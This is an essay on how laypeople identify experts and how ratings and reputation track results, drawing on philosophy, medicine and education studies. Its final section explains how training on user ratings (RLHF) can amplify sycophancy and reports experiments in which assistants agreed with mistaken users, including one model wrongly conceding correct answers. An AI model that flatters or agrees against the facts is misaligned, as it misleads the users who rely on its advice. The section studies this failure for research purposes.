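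An AI system might be able to work out the right answer and still tell users what they hope to hear. It could qualify as an expert under Goldman's 2018 definition because it has the capacity to help. But it would not be a reliable informant, so a fair test of its advice has to score the answers users actually receive.

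## Expertise defined by public trust

Quast defines experts partly by the services they provide to clients, but he still requires them to be competent. The sociologist Steve Fuller thinks Quast should drop that requirement. In *Expertise as a Form of Knowledge*, Fuller (2020) argues that "expert" is a role rather like a priest's. A profession confers the role, and clients accept it when they entrust a problem to the expert.

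### The expert as office-holder

In Fuller's account, a client arrives with an urgent but vague worry, such as an odd pain in the chest. By hiring an expert, he licenses her to decide what sort of problem it is. She may never have seen a case like his, but she can say it belongs to a type that others in her field have dealt with. The client then judges her mainly by whether she tried in good faith, and only secondarily by whether she solved the problem. If he thinks she handled it badly, he needs other experts of the same kind to establish malpractice. If they find against her, her profession may expel her. Fuller says her knowledge will then no longer count as expertise, even though its content hasn't changed.

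He means the comparison with priests seriously, and sees no reason to think that doctors have been more reliable. He says that some homeopathy patients and some chemotherapy patients come to accept that they will die of cancer, and that both groups may be satisfied with their choice. He leaves out the patients who survive. Chemotherapy cures most men whose testicular cancer has spread, and no good trial has shown that homeopathy cures anyone of it.

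There are still good reasons to treat expertise as an office. A court must decide whom to hear before it reaches a verdict, and a hospital must decide who may operate before anyone knows which patients will recover. Both need a status that someone can confer in advance and take away later. Fuller calls the expert community the "corporate underwriter" of expertise because it vouches for its members in situations that no examination could have covered.

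Checking an expert's results also requires trust. A patient who looks up a surgeon's survival rates has to trust whoever compiled them. Similarly, *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) describes the criteria novices use to choose between experts as ways of extending our trust, not of circumventing it. The sociologists Barry Barnes and David Bloor go further. *Expertise and Society* reports their view that even the most objective-looking sciences are social projects, because people with interests decide which questions to ask, which methods to exclude and which projects to fund. If they are right, nobody can count a scientist's true beliefs from a neutral point of view.

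But a profession has to judge its members on something other than their licences. When doctors judge a colleague accused of malpractice, they are deciding whether she should keep her licence, so they can't settle the matter by checking that she has one. They have to ask what she did to the patient. Fuller himself says that impostors sometimes give themselves away by a serious practical error, and that an impostor and a licensed doctor may make the same error and do the same harm but face different punishments. By Fuller's account, Elisha Perkins lost any expertise he had when his medical society expelled him, but the expulsion didn't change how well his metal rods worked.

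### Immersion among practitioners

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans also give other people a large part in making someone an expert, but they do not defend the reputational account. They hold that expertise is largely tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot spell out. Newcomers acquire it by immersing themselves in the language of those who work in the field.

*Expertise and Society* distinguishes several kinds of expertise. Nearly everyone has "ubiquitous" expertise, such as command of a native language. People who can add to a specialised field through research or practice have "contributory" expertise. Those who have learned enough to understand that work but couldn't do it themselves have "interactional" expertise. For example, a journalist who has covered particle physics for twenty years might follow a seminar without being able to run a detector.

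On this view, only experts can make someone an expert, and they do it by training her, not by declaring her one. A virologist with ten years of training in a good laboratory is still an expert if she moves to a village where everyone thinks she is a crank. A man who wins the villagers over with a forged diploma is not an expert, though a purely reputational account would have to count him as one instead of her, at least in the village. *Expertise and Society* compares this kind of view to a race, where the fastest runner still finishes first even though people invented seconds and minutes.

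The account doesn't explain how immersion in a language produces skill, and a world-class pianist's ability to talk about music may have nothing to do with how well she plays. Giubilini and colleagues object that fluency among one's peers isn't enough, because the field must also matter to society. They find it awkward to call someone an expert on what he had for breakfast, or on alchemy. Watson doubts that a field's importance to the public should change what makes someone an expert in it. He asks whether a layperson should sit on a virologist's dissertation committee but not on an astrobiologist's.

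### The disagreement over vaccinating 12-to-15-year-olds

In 2025 the journal *Diametros* published the paper by Giubilini and colleagues with eight responses. The paper starts from a disagreement in September 2021. The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the UK government, decided not to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. It cited evidence linking mRNA vaccines to myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) and considerable uncertainty about the potential harm. Looking mainly at health, it thought the margin of benefit was too small to justify vaccinating all otherwise healthy children of that age. In the United States, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were recommending the vaccine for the same age group on medical grounds. A few days after the JCVI's decision, the UK government authorised the vaccine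 for these children anyway, citing disruption to schooling and harm to mental health.

Giubilini and colleagues argue that none of the five signs Goldman suggests for choosing between experts would have been much use to a parent who wanted to do what the experts said. Parents often can't assess statistical arguments, experts on the two sides may not have differed much in credentials or track record, and it is hard to tell how much incentives have affected anyone's claims.

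The remaining option is to count the experts on each side, which they call "a fragile basis for expert authority" because bad incentives can produce a majority. In a polarised debate, an expert who voices doubts may lose standing or the chance of promotion, so she may publicly agree with a view she doubts. Suppose 60 of 100 experts think a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks and 40 are unsure. If half of the doubters pretend to agree, the public sees a majority of 80 to 20.

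The majority can also be wrong. Between 2015 and 2017, some countries introduced a dengue vaccine although at least one group of experts had warned of its risks. The harm this group foresaw occurred, and trust in vaccination fell sharply in the affected communities. Giubilini and colleagues think it can be right to keep collecting data while a reasonable minority of experts remains unsure, even if most consider the question settled.

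Watson replies that a scientific consensus is much better evidence than a show of hands, because the scientists who share it have been through rigorous training, independent review and years of criticism from their peers. A hundred researchers who have each examined the data do provide more evidence than a hundred who follow one leader, but an outsider may find it hard to tell the two groups apart. In September 2021, the question about children was also too new for a long-standing consensus to exist.

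It also matters what the experts disagreed about. Watson thinks the JCVI and the CDC disagreed about the facts, while the JCVI and the UK government had different aims. He says everyone, including other experts, should suspend judgement until specialists settle the factual question. It would be a mistake to let a group of anti-vaccine campaigners break the tie, because only another expert's opinion can offset an expert's.

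The philosopher Lucie White interprets the first disagreement differently. According to Nowak's summary in *Expertise, Trust and Transparency in Vaccine Policy*, White argues that the British committee considered only the health of the children concerned, while the American advisers considered more values and the whole population. So the two bodies could have given opposite advice while agreeing on every medical fact.

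Watson himself mentions a similar disagreement between soil toxicologists in the United States and Europe, many of them trained at the same institutes, over how much contamination was acceptable. The Americans wanted evidence that soil was harmful before regulating it, while the Europeans wanted evidence that it was safe before allowing it. If the vaccine disagreement was like this, parents needed to know whose interests each body had counted, and suspending judgement about the medical facts would not have helped them.

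### The argument for making trust part of expertise

Giubilini and colleagues think the parents' difficulty points to something about the nature of expertise. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. If experts are people with special access to the truth, we can determine who they are only from a standpoint where we already know the truth.
2. Human beings often can't reach such a standpoint, and non-experts are especially unlikely to. If they could, they would have little use for experts.
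3. So people have to credit someone with knowledge before they can check it. They believe the claim because an expert makes it, and don't call her an expert because they have found the claim true.
4. So we can't decide whether someone is an expert without asking whether a relationship of trust between that person and the relevant community can be justified.
5. So, on matters that affect the public's interests, nobody can be an expert without being trusted as one.

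The public trusts experts' character as well as their knowledge. It relies on them to be honest, to admit uncertainty, and to say when a recommendation rests on a value judgement, such as how much evidence is enough. On this account, being right is neither necessary nor sufficient for expert authority, since experts don't stop being experts just because they turn out to be wrong.

Step 3 fairly describes how most people come to rely on experts. But step 1 is about how we find out who the experts are, and the conclusion is about what makes them experts. Someone can be an expert without being recognized as one, just as somebody committed a particular murder even if nobody ever discovers who. The dengue example also counts against the argument. Giubilini and colleagues use it to show that an ignored minority can be right, and the minority was right about the vaccine before events proved it.

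Step 5 also claims more than step 4. A relationship of trust can be justified without existing, as with Goldman's doctor who is new in town.

### If trust is necessary

Watson argues that, taken literally, step 5 implies that the public could never wrongly distrust an expert. Giubilini and colleagues warn that a lack of trust in public health experts is serious. But if people distrust a health official, by this definition she isn't an expert and has no better claim to their trust than anyone else. Giubilini and colleagues can say that something has gone wrong only if there can be experts who lack the trust they deserve.

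Watson also asks how many people have to trust someone before she becomes an expert. Any number seems arbitrary. If the threshold is half the population, an epidemiologist trusted by 51% on Monday and 49% on Tuesday is no longer an expert, even though her knowledge hasn't changed. Giubilini and colleagues could answer that they define expert authority as the extent to which people trust experts, so it can vary by degree. That answer works for authority as they define it, but they also make trust a condition of being an expert, and for that they still need a number.

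Next, Watson supposes that large parts of the population trust creationist scholars and Darwinist scholars equally. Both groups would then seem to be authorities, although they contradict each other. Giubilini and colleagues have a partial defence, because they say only that trust is necessary for authority, not that it is enough. They could deny the creationists authority on some other ground but, as Watson observes, they don't say what it would be. If it is knowledge or sound method, then an objective test separates the Darwinists from the creationists, and trust does not.

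For Watson, epistemic authority concerns what people ought to believe, so Cassandra could have it without persuading anyone. Someone might defend the definition by saying that an authority nobody heeds has no authority, just as a king nobody obeys has no power, but Watson thinks this confuses epistemic authority with a ruler's power over his subjects.

He suspects that Giubilini and colleagues mean something milder, because they also describe expertise as having features that "warrant" trust. Knowledge, skill and honesty exist whether or not the public notices them. On this charitable reading, these features make someone an expert, and she has expert authority when the public perceives reasons to trust her. The public can therefore wrongly distrust an expert.

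Watson (2025), in *Fake Authority Country*, describes a family of accounts that analyse expert authority from the non-expert's side. On these accounts, a person has expert authority simply if non-experts have good reason to believe that person is an expert. Watson objects that a fraud can also give the public reasons to trust him. A man with perfectly forged diplomas and actors posing as grateful patients would have authority on such an account until somebody exposed him.

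Schüklenk (2024), in *Expertise and Expert Authority*, offers a counterexample of expertise without public trust. He imagines being a leading scientist in biochemical warfare whose government keeps his work and even his existence secret. His field affects the public's interests, and only a handful of colleagues know what he does, but he is no less an expert than people who debate the subject on television. Giubilini and colleagues might reply that his employer trusts him, but then "the relevant public" is one government agency, and expertise no longer requires the general public's trust.

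Watson thinks experts need to trust one another, because no scientist can repeat every experiment her own work depends on, so she relies on her colleagues' skill and integrity. In his view, public opinion adds nothing to this process. He illustrates the danger of letting it decide with the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation that Shell planned to sink in 1995. Shell gave in to objections from environmental groups and cut it up on land instead. According to Collins, whom Watson quotes, all parties later accepted that sinking it would have been better for the environment. Some academics had backed the protesters, which weakens the example, since the dispute was not simply between experts and the public. But if the later assessment was right, Shell's original plan was better for the environment despite the public's disapproval.

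### Trusted and trustworthy

Di Nucci (2025), in *Trusting Experts?*, argues that "expertise requires trust" is either uninteresting or false, depending on what it means. If it means that an expert has to be trustworthy, he thinks it is obvious, because expertise is what makes someone trustworthy in the first place. If it means that people must actually trust the expert, he thinks it is false. Policymakers may not listen to a brilliant researcher who is hopeless at explaining her work, but that doesn't reduce what she knows.

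Di Nucci defends the first half, that all experts are trustworthy, by considering possible counterexamples. An expert without formal qualifications isn't one, he says, because qualifications are only evidence of expertise, and people could trust her even if they don't. He argues that an expert bought by a drug company has sold his expertise, or at least rented it out, and so no longer has it. He finds a reliable but opaque AI system the hardest case. If its advice is consistently right, perhaps we should trust it. But if nobody can explain its advice, policymakers may be unable to defend acting on it, and he doubts that it would then be much of an expert for their purposes.

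The bribed expert is more of a problem than Di Nucci allows. A cardiologist who takes money to praise a useless drug can still read a heart trace correctly, so he has kept his expertise but stopped sharing it honestly. Popa (2025), in *Handling Disagreement in Vaccine Research*, mentions doctors who take part in torture. They have medical knowledge and recognised qualifications, but the public would hardly call them trustworthy. Watson accounts for these cases better by saying that someone who misuses his competence may remain an expert but cease to be an authority. So the claim that expertise requires trustworthiness isn't obvious and may be false.

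Di Nucci also suggests a paradox. If a true expert has to care whether the public believes her, and a trustworthy scientist cares only about evidence, then caring about public trust makes the expert untrustworthy. He admits that he hasn't argued for the second assumption, and it seems too strict. A scientist who makes her data easier to read because she wants people to believe her hasn't altered the data. The worry is more serious when she would have to soften a result to keep the public's trust.

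### Authority on a particular question

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* separates authority from expertise without making either depend on popularity. It assumes a "preemptionist" account of epistemic authority, of the kind Grundmann defends in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*. On this account, an expert's word may replace a layperson's own reasoning about a question instead of being weighed alongside it. If a pharmacist says the dose is 5 milligrams and I had guessed 15, I shouldn't compromise on 10.

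People can also rely on an expert without believing what the expert says on authority. If a doctor explains a diagnosis and a mother accepts it only because it matches what she has read about her son's symptoms, she has used the doctor's help but trusted her own judgement. Believing someone on authority raises a difficulty that expertise alone does not. The mother needs evidence to decide whether the doctor is an authority on the question, but to believe him on his authority she has to stop relying on her own view of the answer.

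An expert can lack authority on a question within her own field, because authority depends on whether her belief about that question is well founded. In the vaccine case, the members of the JCVI were experts on vaccination throughout, but in September 2021 the data on myocarditis may have been too limited for anyone to have authority on whether a healthy 13-year-old would benefit from the vaccine overall. Giubilini and colleagues see the committee's admission of uncertainty as a good example of how experts should behave. The committee was also accurately telling parents how far they could rely on its judgement.

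### What trust contributes

Popa points out that vaccination programmes need a threshold of public trust, because they fail if too few people take part. She suggests that trust could belong to the relationship between experts and the public without being part of the definition of an expert. This would preserve Giubilini and colleagues' practical concern and avoid Watson's objections.

Whether the openness they recommend would increase trust is an empirical question, and their evidence is weak. They link mistrust during the pandemic to falling rates of childhood vaccination. Schüklenk checked two of the sources they cite. One found that greater hesitancy had not reduced parents' intention to get routine vaccines for their children, and the other attributed most of the decline to missed appointments. *Glass Hospitals*, another of the responses, accepts that expertise and trust belong together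 but denies that either requires a general rule of transparency, partly because healthy trust allows some discretion.

Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. Watson cites a finding that British consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food when researchers simply told them about it. Their confidence in the same food fell sharply once they heard that the government was satisfied it was safe.

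The people whom advice affects may still know things that the experts don't. Watson grants that doctors have often overlooked the interests of disabled people by not asking them whether a measure helped. Someone who judges advice only by its truth has good reason to ask disabled people, since they are often best placed to know. Their answers are evidence about whether the measure works, but they don't determine who is an expert.

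Suppose a town of 1,000 people drinks from its west well, and a health officer warns that the well is contaminated and tells everyone to use the east one. If she is right, raising the number of people who trust her from 300 to 900 gets 600 more people to switch to clean water, which may do more good than any further research on the wells. But if she has mixed up her samples and the east well is the contaminated one, the same increase in trust leads 900 people to drink bad water instead of 300.

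## How well a human adviser's standing and ratings track results

Suppose a second health officer contradicts the first and tells the same town that the west well is the clean one. The residents can't analyse water, so they have to choose between the two officers on other grounds. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem.

A chemist could check the officers' claims against her own knowledge, or ask colleagues whose judgement she had already tested that way, but a novice can do neither. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on experts is necessarily blind. Goldman disagrees, because he thinks a novice can have reason to believe that one expert has better reasons than another without knowing what those reasons are.

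### Five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
2. agreement from other experts
3. other experts' appraisals of the two, including their formal credentials
4. signs of interests or biases that could distort what an expert says
5. the experts' track records

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support her conclusion. But he may notice that she can answer all her rival's arguments and that her rival can't answer hers. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that she knows more, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating, which Gorgias taught for a fee.

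Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they copy one another. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true claims in her field and 20% of false ones. She is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true, so a novice who started at even odds should be 80% confident after hearing her endorsement. If a second, equally good expert independently agrees, the odds multiply by four again and the novice's confidence rises to 94%. But a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert says would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement leaves the novice at 80%. By the same arithmetic, two independent experts should outweigh a guru and ten disciples, if all are equally reliable.

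Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument always holds. A disciple's agreement with her guru might add support for his view if she picked him after comparing several gurus, because her choice is then evidence that he is reliable.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept.

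An adviser's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have backed more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot because the other experts have it too.

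### The eclipse

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but they raise a puzzle close to the one in the *Charmides*. If only experts can judge claims in a field, a novice can't judge an expert's old answers any better than new ones.

His solution is that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it is. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that she has some source of knowledge they lack.

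Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner doesn't know what will fix it, but he can see that it runs again after the mechanic works on it. Goldman adds that a treated system should recover faster than untreated ones, a comparison Perkins's patients never made.

A good record can also come from luck. If 1,000 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about 31 of them will get all five right, and a novice who hears only from those 31 will be impressed. Goldman replies that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines, so a lucky guess is unlikely.

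Once novices have identified a few experts by their records, they can give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend. But Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally know the records of the experts in front of him. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. People mostly have to rely on an adviser's standing or previous clients' opinions, and researchers have tested how well each tracks results.

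### Standing among colleagues

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) studied 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts rated, from 0 to 10, how well they expected themselves and one another to do. They then privately answered five to ten factual questions from their field, compared answers, and answered again. The true answers came from sources such as official databases and results not yet published.

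The experts largely agreed on who was best among them. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and the correlation was high even at workshops where most people had just met and had heard a one-minute introduction from each participant. People with more years of experience got higher ratings at every workshop.

These ratings did little to predict who would answer correctly. Across the six workshops, the correlation between status and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, where a positive value means that higher-status experts were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that we can't identify the most accurate people by their status, only by testing them.

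The data are also consistent with higher-status experts being slightly more accurate. Higher status went with greater accuracy in nine of the twelve correlations. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 in both rounds, which would account for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. The real relationship could be stronger, since five or ten questions are a rough measure of what someone knows.

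The main limitation is that the organisers invited only people with relevant training or experience, so the results don't show how experts compare with laypeople. Burgman and colleagues say that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do. Credentials may therefore help a novice find a group of experts but not choose among them.

Within such a group, he may do better to average the answers. After discussion, a workshop's average answers were usually about as accurate as those of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate. This fits Goldman's point about independence, because each person had written down an answer before hearing anyone else's.

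*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* gives similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Accuracy did not clearly differ by title, age, nationality or type of employer. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't, but one difference could easily arise by chance when comparing so many characteristics.

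### Prominence and political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much longer test, which he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about two decades he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically asked them to assign probabilities to three outcomes, such as something increasing, decreasing or staying about the same.

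The experts forecast more accurately than undergraduates who had read a short briefing. But specialists were little more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their own specialism, and simple statistical rules that projected past trends were more accurate than both groups. The experts the media consulted most tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

Tetlock's explanation was that journalists like the bold, confident forecasts made by people who interpret everything through one big idea. People who weigh many considerations are more accurate, but they hedge. This is plausible, though he couldn't make experts famous at random, so his results don't show whether fame made anyone's judgement worse. The questions were also very hard, and if nobody can foresee most political events several years ahead, even excellent judges can't do much better than others.

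Mizrahi makes a broader claim in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, citing evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance. Tetlock's results give this some support for long-range political forecasts, but they don't justify extending it to every field. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters' judgements improve with experience. These forecasters soon find out whether they were right, and everyone knows which forecasts were theirs.

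### Satisfied patients

A patient's satisfaction, unlike an adviser's standing among colleagues, at least comes from someone who received the advice. The best-known evidence that satisfaction can mislead is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). The study used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year, and had records of deaths for 36,428 of them. It followed patients for an average of 3.9 years after measuring their satisfaction, during which 1,396 died.

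The most satisfied quarter of patients had a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%), after adjustment for age, income, illness, earlier use of health care and other differences. If 35 of every 1,000 patients in the least satisfied quarter died over the period, about 44 of every 1,000 comparable patients in the most satisfied quarter would. The most satisfied patients also spent 9% more on prescription drugs and were more likely to be admitted to hospital, though somewhat less likely to visit an emergency department.

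Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by giving them tests and treatments they want but don't need, some of which do harm. Earlier research found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain. But the survey doesn't show that unnecessary treatment killed anyone.

Illness is the chief confounder. Very sick patients may depend more on their doctors, feel more grateful to them and also die sooner. To test this, Fenton and colleagues left out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor. The gap in mortality grew to 44%, though it would have been expected to shrink if those patients had caused it. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used data on 10,157 adults from later years of the same survey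 and links higher satisfaction with both better health and higher spending.

Neither result rules out differences in illness that the survey missed. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, including Fenton, acknowledge in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019) that the 2012 study covered few deaths and that critics thought it might not have adjusted enough for illness.

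Patients rated how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they also gave an overall score. They could answer all five questions truthfully without knowing whether their doctors' advice was correct.

### Evidence that good experiences go with good care

Reviews of many studies have found more favourable results. Doyle, Lennox and Bell (2013) summarised 55 studies in *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* and concluded that better patient experience is associated with safer and more effective care across many diseases and settings. They counted 429 positive associations, 127 cases of no association, and few negative ones.

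Some of the strongest evidence came from an analysis that Doyle and colleagues included, in which better communication by doctors was associated with better adherence to treatment in 125 of 127 studies. A doctor who listens and explains well can therefore improve her patients' health even if her prescriptions are no better than anyone else's. Gorgias helped his brother's patients this way when he persuaded them to take their medicine. The doctor's ratings then track results partly because patients who like her follow her advice.

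Counting associations doesn't measure how strong they are, and journals may be more likely to publish positive findings. Most of the evidence is also observational, so ratings could be a useful sign of safety without causing it. For example, a well-staffed hospital may have both cleaner wards and friendlier nurses.

King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the safety part of the question in *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* and found more mixed results. Of the 30 studies, seven found consistent positive associations, six found none, and 17 had mixed findings. No study linked worse experiences with better safety. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. All the studies concerned hospital or other specialist care, and none was a randomised trial. The reviewers work for a charity that provides patient-experience surveys, so they have the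 kind of interest Goldman tells novices to look for, though they reported the mixed results plainly.

Several of the positive studies in the review show patients reacting to something they could see. In one, patients whose medical records showed harm in hospital rated their care, doctors and nurses lower. Another found higher satisfaction on wards where fewer patients fell. In a third, satisfaction was associated with how safe patients thought their care was, but not with staff views of the hospital's safety culture.

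King and colleagues suggest that specific questions, such as those about communication, might track safety better than one overall score, which is reasonable but unproven. All six studies that found no association used overall measures, but so did five of the seven that found a consistent association.

Ratings also correlate with some results after patients leave hospital. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites a finding that patients who were satisfied with their care and discharge planning were less likely to return within 30 days. According to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent an average of $2,698 less per patient over 30 days when patients had major surgery at higher-rated hospitals, mainly because of lower costs for later care and fewer readmissions.

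These findings are compatible with the 2012 mortality study because they measure different things. A patient knows within weeks whether he understood his discharge instructions and whether he had to go back to hospital, but he is much less likely to know whether a drug he was glad to get has slightly raised his risk of dying over the next four years.

### Student ratings and later courses

Teaching allows a better test than medicine when students can't choose their teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams. In mathematics, the professors also divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor can't do much to raise his own students'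 scores.

After introductory calculus, the students have to take more advanced courses that build on it, even if they plan to major in the humanities. Carrell and West could therefore measure how much each calculus professor improved students' results in the introductory course and in the later ones.

Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in the introductory course. But those professors' students tended to do worse in later courses, and ratings were negatively correlated with later achievement. The calculus professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in his own course.

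Random assignment prevents stronger students from seeking out particular professors, the usual confounder, but it doesn't explain why the results reversed. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have coached students for it rather than building lasting understanding. Or students with an unhelpful professor may have learned to study on their own, which helped them later. It is unclear how far results from compulsory calculus at a military academy apply elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West described ratings across all subjects as poor predictors of later achievement, which is a weaker claim than that higher ratings predict lower achievement.

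Credentials tracked results better here than in Burgman's workshops. Students whose professors had higher rank, more experience and doctorates did worse in the introductory course but better in the later ones. A student who wanted to become an engineer would have done better to choose a calculus professor by these credentials than by ratings.

### When ratings track results

Ratings are most useful when clients give them after learning the result. The Air Force students rated their calculus professor before they had used calculus in an engineering course. The academy could ask them again two years later, though by then some might have forgotten which professor taught them. A company that asks customers for a rating right after a call learns how the call went, but not whether the advice worked.

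Clients also have to be able to see the result and connect it with the advice. Even a quick and obvious result can mislead a client who has nothing to compare it with. Suppose a man with new back pain asks for a scan, gets one, and feels better six weeks later. He may give the doctor the top rating, although most back pain of this kind improves without a scan.

Ratings track results better when the adviser gains nothing by pleasing people at the expense of those results. If a doctor's pay depends on her patients' ratings, she has a reason to order a scan a patient asks for even when she knows it won't help. Ratings that tracked good care before pay depended on them can then become less accurate, because doctors can raise them by agreeing to requests as well as by treating patients better. An adviser whose income depends on results that clients can check has much less reason to please them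 with bad advice.

In the town with two wells, how well the residents can judge the officers depends on how soon the contaminant makes people ill. If it is a bacterium that does so within days, the residents will soon see which officer was right, and their opinion of her will be useful to the next town that needs advice. But arsenic can cause cancer decades later, so if the nearer well contains it, the residents may spend years praising the officer who told them that the well was safe.

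## What happens when AI advice is trained and ranked on users' ratings

When developers train an AI model on users' ratings, it becomes more likely to give answers similar to those people rated highly, whether people liked them for being correct or for agreeing with them. A doctor whose pay depends on her patients' ratings can still refuse to order a scan she thinks is useless. The model does not have this independence, because the training changes which answers it gives.

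### How RLHF works

Developers usually train on ratings through RLHF. They start with a language model that can already write fluent answers, and then go through three stages:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The answers people tend to choose get higher scores.
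3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far it can move from where it started.

The third stage uses a reward model because it involves far more answers than people could read.

In the second stage, developers commonly assume that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores, r(a) and r(b):

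P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(a) − r(b). If the scores are equal, people choose answer a half the time. They choose it about 73% of the time if it is 1 point ahead and about 95% if it is 3 points ahead. The formula doesn't include the reasons for their choices. Correct answers will mostly score highest if raters look up the facts, and pleasant ones will if raters go by tone.

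### From 62% to 99%

Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics will cure his cold and asks whether to take some leftover ones. The correct answer, which contradicts him, scores 1.0, while a wrong answer that agrees with him scores 1.5. The difference is 0.5, so by the formula raters choose the wrong answer about 62% of the time.

Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time, and the developer trains it using a penalty of weight 0.1 for departing from those starting probabilities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result of this training. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/w), where r is the answer's score and w is the penalty weight, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The wrong answer scores 0.5 higher, so its odds become e^(0.5/0.1) = e^5, or about 148 to 1. The model therefore gives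 the wrong answer about 99% of the time after training.

The raters' own odds were only about 1.65 to 1. Dividing the score difference by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, which raises the odds to the tenth power.

Training goes past 62% because it maximizes the average score minus the penalty, rather than reproducing the raters' choices. Similarly, a company that finds 62% of customers prefer one of two slogans would print that slogan on all its posters. Moving from 50% to 99.3% wrong answers raises the average score by about 0.247 and the penalty by about 0.065. Going to 100% would add only 0.003 to the score but 0.004 to the penalty, so training stops at 99.3%.

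The result depends on the penalty weight and on how the model starts:

| Penalty weight | Wrong answers after training, if the model starts at 50% | Wrong answers after training, if the model starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 60% |

So a model that nearly always gives the right answer can stay accurate under mild training on biased ratings, but not under strong training. Real models can give countless different answers, and real training only approximates the formula, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how often chatbots are wrong.

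The same arithmetic can also make answers more accurate. If the correct answer had scored 1.5 and the wrong one 1.0, raters would have preferred the correct answer 62% of the time, and the trained model would have given it 99% of the time. Raters don't need to be very good judges for RLHF to work, as long as they prefer the correct answer more often than not on each question.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a mistaken user over correcting them. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept only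 the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, the selected reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the researchers wrote the false beliefs into the questions, the 30–40% figure may not hold for ordinary conversations.

They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from making a model more agreeable. In the antibiotics example, it subtracts 0.5 from the score of the agreeing answer, and the model stays at 50%. To apply it, the developer has to know that the user's belief is false, which a rater who chose the wrong answer didn't know. Even then, the correction only keeps the model from getting worse.

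### What experiments have found

This problem is called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) found it in five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27%.

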